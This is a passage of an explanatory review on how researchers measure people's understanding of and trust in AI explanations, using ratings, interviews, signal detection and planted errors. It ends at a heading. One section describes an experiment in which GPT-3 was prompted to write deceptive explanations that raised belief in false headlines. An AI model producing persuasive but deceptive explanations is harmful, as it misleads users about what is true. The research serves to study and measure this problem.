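Whether people who trust AI more also rely on it more is a separate question from whether they rely on it wisely. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed research on automation and found that the correlation between trust and reliance across people was, on average, quite low. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, another review, reports that when people say they trust a system less, they do not consistently rely on it less. One possible reason is that, as Raees and Papangelis point out, people sometimes have to use a system they distrust.

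A more recent paper, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), reports a stronger link. In its experiment, 208 people looked at an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and either used each verdict or asked for more research. Trust correlated with use of the verdicts at 0.425, which means it accounted for about 18% of the variation in use.

That number is hard to reconcile with others in the paper. Warren and colleagues divided participants into three groups by type of explanation and reported a negative correlation between trust and reliance in every group (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Combining three negative correlations can produce a positive one only if the groups differ substantially in both trust and reliance, and they did not differ significantly in either. The minus signs may be a mistake. Even without them, the three correlations average only 0.29, so the strength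 of the link is uncertain.

Among the same participants, those who trusted the AI more reported relying more on its explanations (a correlation of 0.26) and less on the source documents (−0.29). If trust leads people to check less, those who give high ratings could be at greater risk of being misled. But participants rated their trust at the end, so those who checked the documents may have trusted the AI less because they had found reasons for doubt.

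### What ratings may still be good for

Ratings may help predict whether people will refuse to use a system, in which case its explanations cannot help them. *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence* (Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies and found that trust and attitudes predicted whether people intended to use AI, but people don't always do what they intend. The choice of agent in the driving experiment was also hypothetical. Still, people who dislike a system will probably avoid it when they can. Buçinca and colleagues also suggest that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI's explanations, and recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance.

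Ratings can also vary with the quality of advice when people can check it. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants could open the documents behind each verdict, and all but three did so at least once. They rated the explanations' usefulness 5.30 out of 7 when the AI was right and 4.56 when it was wrong. But a low rating may only mean that people disagreed with the AI's answer, as with the exam questions in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

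Sometimes the goal of an explanation is to satisfy the user. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* gives the example of a patient who wants to know that a prescription treats her illness but doesn't care about the chemistry. A brief explanation is enough if it reassures her, and the most direct way to find out is to ask whether she is satisfied. Her answer can't show whether the prescription is right for her illness, so someone else has to check that first.

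## What interviews and thinking aloud reveal, and how they change the answers

Two loan applicants might both rate a refusal letter 4 out of 5, one because she believes her income was the problem and the other because he skimmed it and liked the polite tone. To find out why they gave that rating, a researcher has to let them answer in their own words. Those answers give more detail than ratings, but people are often wrong about their own reasons, and the researcher's questions can change what they say.

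### Three ways to collect people's own words

For a semi-structured interview, the researcher prepares a list of questions but can change their order and add others. If the applicant says she needs to earn more, the researcher can ask how much more and why she thinks that would be enough.

In a think-aloud session, participants say what they are thinking while they do a task. The applicant might read out the line about her income, wonder whether the lender counted her overtime and never mention her address. Her words and a screen recording can also show whether she read the explanation or went straight to the decision.

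A survey can collect open written answers from hundreds of people through a text box, but nobody can ask them what they meant. People may also hold more back in writing than they would aloud. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, cite a study of creativity that linked writing ideas down, rather than saying them, with evaluation and censorship.

### Turning comments into counts

Researchers then code the text, which means labeling each relevant passage. They may create the labels as they read and group them into themes, or they may look for one thing, such as any sign of suspicion. Comments are often ambiguous ("I suppose that's right" could express agreement or doubt), so two people usually code some of the same material separately and compare their results.

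Two coders can agree on most comments and still disagree about many of the ones that matter. Suppose they read 100 comments about the letter, each marks 20 as suspicious, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Only 10 of those 80 are comments they both marked as suspicious, and the other 70 are comments neither marked.

| | Second coder: suspicious | Second coder: not suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: suspicious | 10 | 10 |
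| First coder: not suspicious | 10 | 70 |

Most of their agreement concerns comments that neither found suspicious. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each coder marked a random 20% of the comments "suspicious", both would choose "suspicious" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them and "not suspicious" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Chance agreement is therefore 68%. With observed agreement of 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

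Kappa measures the reliability of the coding. If the letter misled the applicant but she says it was perfectly clear, both coders will correctly mark her comment as not suspicious.

### What data scientists made of the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, combined interviews, observation and written answers. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company, for about 40 minutes each, about what goes wrong in their daily work. They identified six common problems from the transcripts, such as missing values filled in badly. They then built these problems into a task that used old US census data and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

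Eleven other data scientists examined the model with one of two popular tools that chart how each feature affects the predictions. For one of the planted problems, the researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the chart showed a sharp peak there. Only four participants recognized that something was wrong. Another remarked on the peak but accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

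The chart was faithful, because the model did favour 38-year-olds. It misled this participant about the world, since being 38 does not make people rich. A more accurate explanation of the model would not have helped them, and an agreement rating would have hidden the mistake. On average, participants rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 but found only 2.5 of the six problems. The researchers gave credit even for mentioning confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing.

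The recordings also showed why people trusted the tools. One participant did not fully understand the numbers but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason. Another had never seen charts of a model before and found them "very transparent". By contrast, two participants used their tool too little, one of them because it offered pictures without any interpretation.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. One of these participants found the mislabeled chart plausible, writing that a college education, full-time work, marriage and "white race" indicated a high income, which "makes actual sense". Few of the people surveyed could accurately describe what the charts' axes represented.

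However, the ratings were more sensitive than the comments in one respect. People who saw the rearranged charts were significantly less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to write that anything was suspicious, and few people in either group did. Two researchers coded the written answers of about 24 people (12%) for suspicion and agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1. Since suspicion was rare, that agreement may depend on a handful of suspicious answers.

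Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone's thoughts is relatively reliable for what it contains, but not for what it omits. In the Eurovision experiment, nobody commented that the explanations praised performances the AI had supposedly never heard, but some participants may have noticed this without mentioning it.

A later experiment supported the impression that people accepted the charts instead of investigating. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) studied 119 practitioners, some with access to such tools and some without. The group with the tools spent about a fifth as long on the task and was 17% less accurate about the data and the model.

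### Understanding that shrinks when people examine it

People often believe they know how a zip or a bicycle works until somebody asks them to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI system produce the same illusion.

The participants played private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Red shading marked details that raised the estimate, and blue shading marked details that lowered it. After exploring the table, participants wrote 50 to 100 words on how the system worked. They then answered eight questions about what the system would predict and finally saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to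 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of each feature, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood how features interacted.

| Average self-rated understanding | Supervised by video (40 people) | Working alone online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
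| After answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing lowered the ratings significantly only among the supervised participants, who spent an average of 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 minutes for the online workers. Perhaps they tried harder and noticed the gaps in their knowledge. But they also came from a university and had a researcher watching, which may have made them more modest.

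Answering the questions did not lower people's confidence in either group, but learning their scores did. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. So people had learned something from the explanations, but much less than they thought, and they could not tell this from answering the questions.

The online workers finished below the 4.33 they had reported before seeing any explanation. Much of their overconfidence therefore existed before the explanations. Chromik and colleagues had no group that went through all the stages without explanations, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the illusion the explanations caused.

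The researchers had only six of the supervised participants think aloud, because talking takes mental effort and could affect performance. Their recordings show how people can build a false picture of a system from explanations of single cases. One participant soon said that credit history affected the prediction independently of everything else, then found a case that contradicted this. Others remembered part of a pattern, such as self-employed people in rural areas being high risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also mattered. Some called the AI illogical when an effect contradicted their expectations.

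*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper about people who ask chatbots for personal advice, argues that a chatbot can easily create the same illusion because it turns a user's problem into a neat story with reasons, consequences and familiar examples. Users then feel that the matter is clear and see less need to check it elsewhere. The argument rests on the earlier psychology and on Chromik and colleagues' experiment, which used coloured tables, so it is a plausible prediction about chatbots more than a finding. An interviewer could test it by asking users to apply the advice to a new case.

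### The reasons people give for their own judgements

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents evidence that people often don't know the reasons for their own judgments, so their answers to an interview question like "Why did you trust the letter?" may be wrong. In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers asked about it directly.

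In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly, then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Most of those who saw the cold version found all three irritating. His coldness had caused this irritation, but they said the traits had made them dislike him. Similarly, a user who dislikes an AI's answer may sincerely complain that its explanation lacked detail.

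Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly have caused their judgement, much as an outsider would. People can therefore be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. The law students who distrusted the bail classifier had rules about race in front of them, so their stated reasons are fairly credible. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

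Ericsson and Simon replied that people could not have answered many of these questions from memory. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students who had memorized the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Such a student may remember thinking of her mother's laundry, but she cannot remember how she would have answered without the word pair. Ericsson and Simon also objected that researchers often asked too late, or asked for a general summary instead of a particular thought.

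They argued that people can report what they are paying attention to, and that saying it aloud does not change their thinking. In a card-sorting experiment they reviewed, people stated a rule before placing each card, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. But having to give reasons, or other information that people would not normally attend to, can change how they think.

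The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. People can answer "What are you looking at now?" by reporting what they are attending to, whereas "What made you trust it?" encourages them to theorize about their reasons. Even simple thinking aloud may affect how people respond to AI explanations. Students who talked through the food task preferred a different kind of explanation from online workers who did it silently, though the groups also differed in other ways.

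### Favouring the interviewer's work

Researchers often interview people about explanations that the researchers designed themselves. In *Yours is Better!*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how much this kind of connection can affect answers. In 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India, they showed men two video clips on two identical phones and asked which clip looked better, or whether both looked the same.

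In the first experiment, the clips were identical, but the interviewer said that one phone used her new video player. Of 200 participants, 103 preferred her clip, 41 preferred the other (a ratio of about 2.5 to 1) and 56 saw no difference. When a foreign researcher interviewed rickshaw drivers through a translator, 35 preferred the interviewer's clip and 7 preferred the other, a ratio of 5 to 1.

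In their second experiment, Dell and colleagues made one clip visibly worse by cutting its resolution and halving its frame rate. When the interviewer claimed neither clip, only 4 of 50 drivers preferred the bad one. When the foreign interviewer presented the bad clip as her own, 27 of 50 preferred it and 19 preferred the good one. The rise from 4 to 27 is too large to be chance, though the difference between 27 and 19 could be. University students were swayed less, with the number who chose the bad clip rising from 1 of 50 to 10 of 50.

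Participants often gave detailed reasons. One student who had watched two identical clips praised the interviewer's clip for its "better frame rate". Dell and colleagues concluded that such people saw a difference and were not just being polite, but this is hard to establish from their comments because a polite person can also invent details. Either way, a specific and thoughtful comment doesn't prove that the quality it describes exists.

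The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, since all the interviewers were women, all the participants were men, and the translator's presence meant that the drivers faced two people instead of one. Dell and colleagues recommend that interviewers distance themselves from the product and ask for facts more than opinions, both of which are easy to do. The loan applicant might call the letter helpful to please its designer. But if the interviewer asks what would happen if she reapplied with a higher income, she has no reason to say out of politeness that the lender would approve her, so that answer reveals her false belief.

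### When the question invites suspicion

Asking "Was anything in this letter misleading?" gives the applicant a reason to look for faults she might not have looked for otherwise. Ericsson and Simon describe a similar effect on drivers told to report every traffic hazard they see. The instruction adds a mental process to driving, because the drivers must keep checking whether what they see counts as a hazard.

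People also tend to confirm an influence once somebody suggests it. Nisbett and Wilson had students watch a film while a power saw ran in the corridor, then asked whether the noise had affected their ratings of the film. The noise had made no detectable difference, but 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. In another experiment, students read a passage from a novel, and 86% of those whose version described a baby's dirty crib said the description had increased the passage's emotional impact. Students whose version left it out reported practically the same impact. Nisbett and Wilson allow that some students may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

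The same problem may have affected the sessions run by Kaur and colleagues. Ten of the 11 data scientists recognized that the census data might be out of date, but the researchers had asked them whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today. Only one noticed that the data listed the same kind of government job under three names, when the researchers had asked only how type of employment related to income. The outdated data may also have been easier to spot, but a researcher who counted both results as unprompted suspicion would overestimate how alert people are.

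Leading questions do not always produce the answer they suggest. The shoppers rejected the suggestion that position had influenced them, probably because it seemed absurd. Chromik and colleagues mention a case study of fraud detection in which users did not question the explanations even when the researchers provoked them to.

None of these experiments tested the effect of the word "misleading". To do that, a researcher could give some people a faithful letter and others an unfaithful one, then ask half of each group a neutral question and the other half whether the letter was misleading. If the second question increased objections to both letters equally, it would have made people more suspicious without helping them recognize the unfaithful one. Similarly, the warning about errors in film recommendations made people report more errors in accurate explanations. In an ordinary interview,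 it is safest to begin with "What did you make of the letter?" and leave any mention of misleading to the end.

### What a dozen interviews can support

One interview is enough to show that a misunderstanding can happen. The data scientist who accepted the peak at age 38 showed that a faithful chart can mislead a trained user. Interviews can also turn up things researchers had not thought to ask about. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes sessions held to find out which format of an explanation tool ten machine-learning practitioners preferred. Participants often used all the formats and asked to be able to switch between them. Most used the tool successfully but struggled with some of the statistical ideas behind it. A survey question asking them to pick a favourite format would have missed both findings.

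The chance of meeting a problem at least once depends on how common it is. If a share *p* of users misread an explanation in some way, and *n* randomly chosen people take part, that chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A misreading that affects 20% of users has a 74% chance of turning up among six people and a 91% chance among 11. For one that affects 5% of users, the chances are only 26% and 43%. These figures assume that the interviewer recognizes every misreading and that the participants resemble the eventual users. Kaur and colleagues recruited their 11 participants from one company, and they did not claim that the six problems from their first interviews were a complete list.

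Small samples are much worse at showing how common a problem is. Four of 11 people noticed the peak at age 38, so by the Wilson formula, the share among all similar users could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. Even if none of 11 interviewed applicants had misunderstood the refusal letter, the true share who misunderstand it could be as high as 26%.

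## Asking whether the AI's answer is correct

Interviews can uncover a false belief, but researchers have to interpret what people say before they can count anything. A direct accuracy question avoids this step because the researcher only compares each reply with an answer key. Palod and colleagues used such a question to compare five ways of presenting an AI's solutions to exam problems.

### Exam problems with half the answers wrong

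The problems came from a hard entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. One was to find the integral of (x² cos x)/(1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, given four possible answers. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates because they wanted people who could follow an explanation of the solution but probably couldn't solve the problem themselves. Someone who can work out the integral doesn't need the explanation, so their judgment of the answer would show little about the explanation's effect.

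Each participant judged eight of the AI's answers, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. They assigned 25 people to each of five groups, which saw:

- the answer alone;
- the answer and the reasoning trace that DeepSeek R1 wrote before giving it;
- the answer and a summary of that trace, written by another model;
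- the answer and a post-hoc explanation, in which DeepSeek V3 argued that the answer was correct;
- the answer and V3's arguments both for and against it.

Participants received $3 for taking part and a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgement. Without the bonus, some might have answered yes every time to finish sooner. Every participant was offered the bonus, so the experiment can't show how much difference it made. Guessing would have earned an average bonus of $1 out of a possible $2, and even the best groups averaged only about $1.21 per person.

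The two best groups were the one that saw the reasoning trace and the one that saw the arguments for and against. Each made the right judgement 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the group that saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

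### Separating skill from a leaning towards "correct"

A participant who always says the AI is correct accepts every answer, right or wrong. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate this bias from skill at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) applies the theory to study how well people can tell AI-written replies from human ones.

The theory assumes that each answer gives the reader an impression of how sound it is. These impressions vary along a bell curve, and the curve for right answers is centred somewhat higher than the curve for wrong ones. The reader says "correct" whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. If H is the share of right answers that the reader accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts, then:

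- discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), the distance between the centres of the two curves;
- response bias is c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, which shows how strict the threshold is.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the reader can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. If half the answers are wrong, a reader with a d′ of 1 and no leaning towards either judgement would be right 69% of the time. A negative c means the reader leans towards judging answers "correct".

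People who saw the reasoning trace accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. Since z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.54) is 0.10, their d′ is 0.57 and their c is −0.39. The table shows d′ and c for all five groups, calculated the same way.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
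| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

People who read the trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who read arguments for and against. They were also more likely to judge an answer correct, as were people who read post-hoc explanations. These results fit the conclusion that the explanations are persuasive, but not that they are uninformative.

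Palod and colleagues write that only people who saw both sides of the argument accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group. In their figures, the summary and trace groups also did both, though the trace group's advantage on wrong answers was only 0.2 percentage points.

All of these differences are uncertain. With about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones in each group, the standard error of each d′ is about 0.18, so the 95% interval for the trace group runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. The largest difference between any two groups, 0.42, has a standard error of 0.26 and could easily be due to chance. Even the four explanation groups combined, with an average d′ of 0.49, do not differ reliably from the answer-only group. The differences in leaning are no more certain. These calculations assume that the judgements are independent, but each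 person made eight and everyone saw the same four problems, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. An experiment would need about 75 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.42.

Splitting the groups by how well people knew the problem leaves even fewer people in each. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants marked whether they knew the solution, might be able to find it or couldn't solve the problem. Palod and colleagues conclude that arguments for and against help most when people are unsure of themselves. The results for people who thought they might find the solution fit this, since they judged correctly 64.0% of the time with both arguments and 47.4% with the answer alone. But among people who couldn't solve the problem, those who read the trace did slightly better (58.9%) than those who read both arguments (56.7%).

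Researchers often want a d′ for each person, but eight judgements are too few to estimate it well. Someone who accepts all four right answers has an H of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, a 2026 paper on telling AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction that adds half a hit and one trial. Four out of four then becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. If the same person accepts two of the four wrong answers, her corrected F is 50% and her d′ is 1.28. Accepting one more wrong answer would lower her d′ to 0.76.

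### Why the leaning changes

People are not always inclined to accept what an AI tells them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets in which people made decisions with an AI's advice, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted people's first judgements, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% where it was wrong.

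Those shares give a d′ of 0.43, similar to that of the exam groups, but a c of +0.63, which indicates a strong tendency to reject the advice. Most of the exam participants had no answer of their own to defend, which may explain the difference. The comparison is rough, because the figures from Berger and colleagues cover only cases of disagreement. Still, these people rejected most of both the right and the wrong advice that contradicted them, so a low rate of accepting wrong answers is not enough to prove that people can recognize them.

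Payment can also affect the leaning. Palod and colleagues paid the same for accepting a right answer as for rejecting a wrong one, and half the answers were wrong, so the most profitable strategy was not to lean either way. But leaning cost the trace group less than two cents per person over the whole experiment, because with the same d′ and no leaning they would have judged 61.3% of the answers correctly instead of about 60.5%. A patient who follows wrong medical advice may lose far more than one who ignores good advice. To study that situation, a researcher could deduct more for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one.

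### False trust depends on how often the AI is wrong

Palod and colleagues' main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was lowest for people who saw arguments for and against (40.9%), followed by the trace (41.9%), the summary (43.6%) and the post-hoc explanation (43.9%), and highest for people who saw no explanation (47.3%). Palod and colleagues write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but both figures are lower than the one for no explanation. They attribute the high figure in the no-explanation group to participants' limited knowledge of the subject.

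A high rate of false trust can have several causes. If *a* is the share of the AI's answers that are right, then

false trust = F(1 − *a*) / [H*a* + F(1 − *a*)]

In the experiment, *a* was 50%. Suppose instead that the AI is right 95% of the time and that people who read its reasoning traces still accept 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they would accept about 713 of the 950 right ones and 27 of the 50 wrong ones. False trust would be 27/740, or about 4%, although people would be no better at recognizing wrong answers. In practice, they might be worse, since people who have learned that an AI is usually right may accept more of its answers.

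A false trust rate means little without the AI's error rate. Someone who accepts every answer has false trust of 50% when half the answers are wrong and 5% when one in twenty is wrong. Palod and colleagues chose an AI that was wrong half the time partly because false trust would have been rare with a near-perfect AI, regardless of the explanations people read. This makes the groups easier to compare, but the 41.9% figure doesn't estimate how often users of a real system would be misled.

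False trust also depends on leaning. With a d′ of 0.57 and no leaning, the trace group's false trust would have been 38.7%, lower than any group's in the experiment. A stricter threshold for accepting answers can therefore lower false trust even if people are no better at judging them. For example, someone who accepts only one answer, which happens to be correct, has no false trust.

### Explanations that felt helpful

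Participants most often said the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer when they saw V3's post-hoc explanations (83.0%), followed by arguments for and against (72.4%), summaries (64.0%) and R1's own traces (56.5%).

People who found a trace helpful accepted the AI's answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% for those who did not. They were also less often right about whether the answer was correct (55.8% compared with 66.7%). This doesn't prove that the trace persuaded them, because people who already thought the answer was right may have been more willing to call the trace helpful.

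The percentages also imply that participants found the trace helpful for about 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so a "yes" to the helpfulness question was weak evidence that the answer was right. For post-hoc explanations, the shares were about 84% and 82%, so V3's arguments for wrong answers seemed almost as helpful to participants as its arguments for right ones.

### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

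Researchers can also measure how much people believe an answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, showed 589 people 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). An AI then labelled the headline true or false, wrongly about half the time, and participants could change their rating.

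According to the preprint *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), 289 of these people saw only the labels. The other 300 also saw an explanation by GPT-3, which is now long outdated. To get deceptive explanations, the researchers had GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "This is TRUE because…" for a false headline. They kept only explanations that passed their quality checks, so participants saw better ones than GPT-3 typically wrote.

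The average ratings below follow from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| AI's feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct label and honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong label and deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

A wrong label alone nearly erased the difference in how much people believed true and false headlines. Adding a deceptive explanation led people to believe false headlines slightly more than true ones.

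The explanation itself added about 0.25 points in each direction. Danry and colleagues report a further fall of 0.72 for true headlines, but that is only one of the four model terms that apply here. The full change is −0.07 + 0.22 + 0.32 − 0.72, or −0.25. This effect is modest on a five-point scale, but it was enough to reverse the order of the two averages.

Honest explanations also moved people towards the AI's label, by 0.07 points for false headlines and 0.15 for true ones. Explanations therefore made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong, with a larger increase when it was wrong.

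Danry and colleagues also compared how much people changed their ratings after reading honest and deceptive explanations. The deceptive ones changed ratings more, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers suggest that novelty or emotional content may have made the deceptive explanations more persuasive. A simpler possibility is that people already had some idea which headlines were true. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one.

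Some people seem to have noticed bad arguments. Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when the stated reasons did not logically support the label (*p* = 0.02), though the researchers found no such effect for true headlines. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more than others did when the explanation was deceptive. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation could have made them feel more knowledgeable.

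Another 610 people rated trivia statements instead of headlines, but for them explanations had no significant effect beyond that of the label. Most of the harm came from the wrong labels themselves, since people who saw only a wrong label rated false statements 3.48 on average and true ones 2.43.

One of the trivia examples also shows how much these methods depend on the answer key. The preprint lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement. Its deceptive explanation is that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are bright orange, so the "honest" and "deceptive" labels are swapped. The mistake may affect only the printed example, but if the experiment used the same key, participants who knew the facts would have counted as misled.

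### Confidence and the length of an explanation

The answer to a yes-or-no question doesn't show whether someone is guessing or certain. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) instead asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. Each person judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice exam questions or to short trivia questions. The researchers chose hard questions, and the models answered 50% to 63% of them correctly.

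Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination from these estimates using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations had average AUCs between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to their answers, had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. The internal confidence therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

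Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, an AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.32, which is within the range Palod and colleagues found with different questions, models and participants. The true AUC could be slightly higher. When a right and a wrong answer receive the same rating, the formula Steyvers and colleagues print counts the pair as zero, while the standard formula counts it as half. People often repeat round numbers such as 80%, which creates these ties, so the reported AUC would be too low if the analysis followed the printed formula.

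Another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how certain they sounded. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The shortest versions contained only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]," with no reasons.

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling which answers were right. The average AUC was 0.54 with explanations of a hundred words and 0.57 with bare statements such as "I am sure." The researchers had varied how certain each version sounded regardless of the model's actual confidence, so the bare statements didn't indicate whether an answer was right, and people who read only those had to rely on what they already knew.

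Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's AUCs were higher in these cases than with the ordinary explanations. An explanation can therefore help people judge an answer by accurately conveying how likely it is to be wrong, even if they can't assess the reasons it gives.

However, better judgement did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People can know that an answer is probably wrong without knowing which of the other three is right.

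### Judging the answer without judging the explanation

In all of these experiments, people judged the AI's answer, but judging the answer correctly does not show that they judged its explanation correctly. A student who can solve the integral may accept the right answer without reading the explanation. Another may reject a wrong answer because it looks odd, yet believe every false step in its explanation. The researcher would mark both students' judgments as correct.

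*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that a model can also reach a right answer through flawed reasoning. A participant who notices the flaw and therefore rejects the answer would lose 25 cents despite having read carefully. When an explanation argues both for and against an answer, it is unclear what a correct judgement of the explanation would be, because one half always argues for a false conclusion.

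To find out whether people recognize a bad explanation, researchers need to ask about it separately. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a moral scenario with a picture, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. They planted errors in some of the reasoning. Participants first answered yes or no to "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" and then rated their agreement with the verdict from 1 to 7.

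| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Counting a yes to a planted error as a hit and a yes to clean reasoning as a false alarm gives a d′ of 0.75 for missing steps, 1.51 for contradictions and 1.44 for invented details. People were fairly good at spotting errors they could point to, but they overlooked most missing steps. Their agreement with the verdict hardly changed when a step was missing, so a researcher who had asked only about the verdict would have learned little about whether people noticed the gap. Some participants may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to count as an error.

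Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, made the task more specific by asking 50 people which step was wrong. They started with problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in six formats, then planted one error in some of the solutions. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the correct solutions. When the solution began with an explicit plan, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, yet slightly more people named this format as their favourite (26%, compared with 22% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning).

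Lim and colleagues also emphasize that people reported more errors that didn't exist when using the formats they considered best for checking. The evidence for this is weak, since the rates of 7.7% and 19.2% are consistent with 2 and 5 false alarms out of 26. The difference in finding real errors is much larger.

People are less likely to be right by luck when asked to find the faulty step than when asked whether the answer is correct, and their responses also show whether they understood that part of the argument. But the answer key records only whether each step is sound. A model could write a flawless solution to the integral after reaching the answer in some other way, and a reader who checked every line correctly would have no reason to suspect this.

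## Asking whether the explanation shows how the system reached its answer

A researcher could also ask readers directly whether an explanation describes how the system got its answer. Palod and colleagues asked a similar question, whether an explanation had helped, but they had no correct answers to compare the responses with. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers should not use people's judgements of explanations to measure faithfulness at all.

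### The argument against asking
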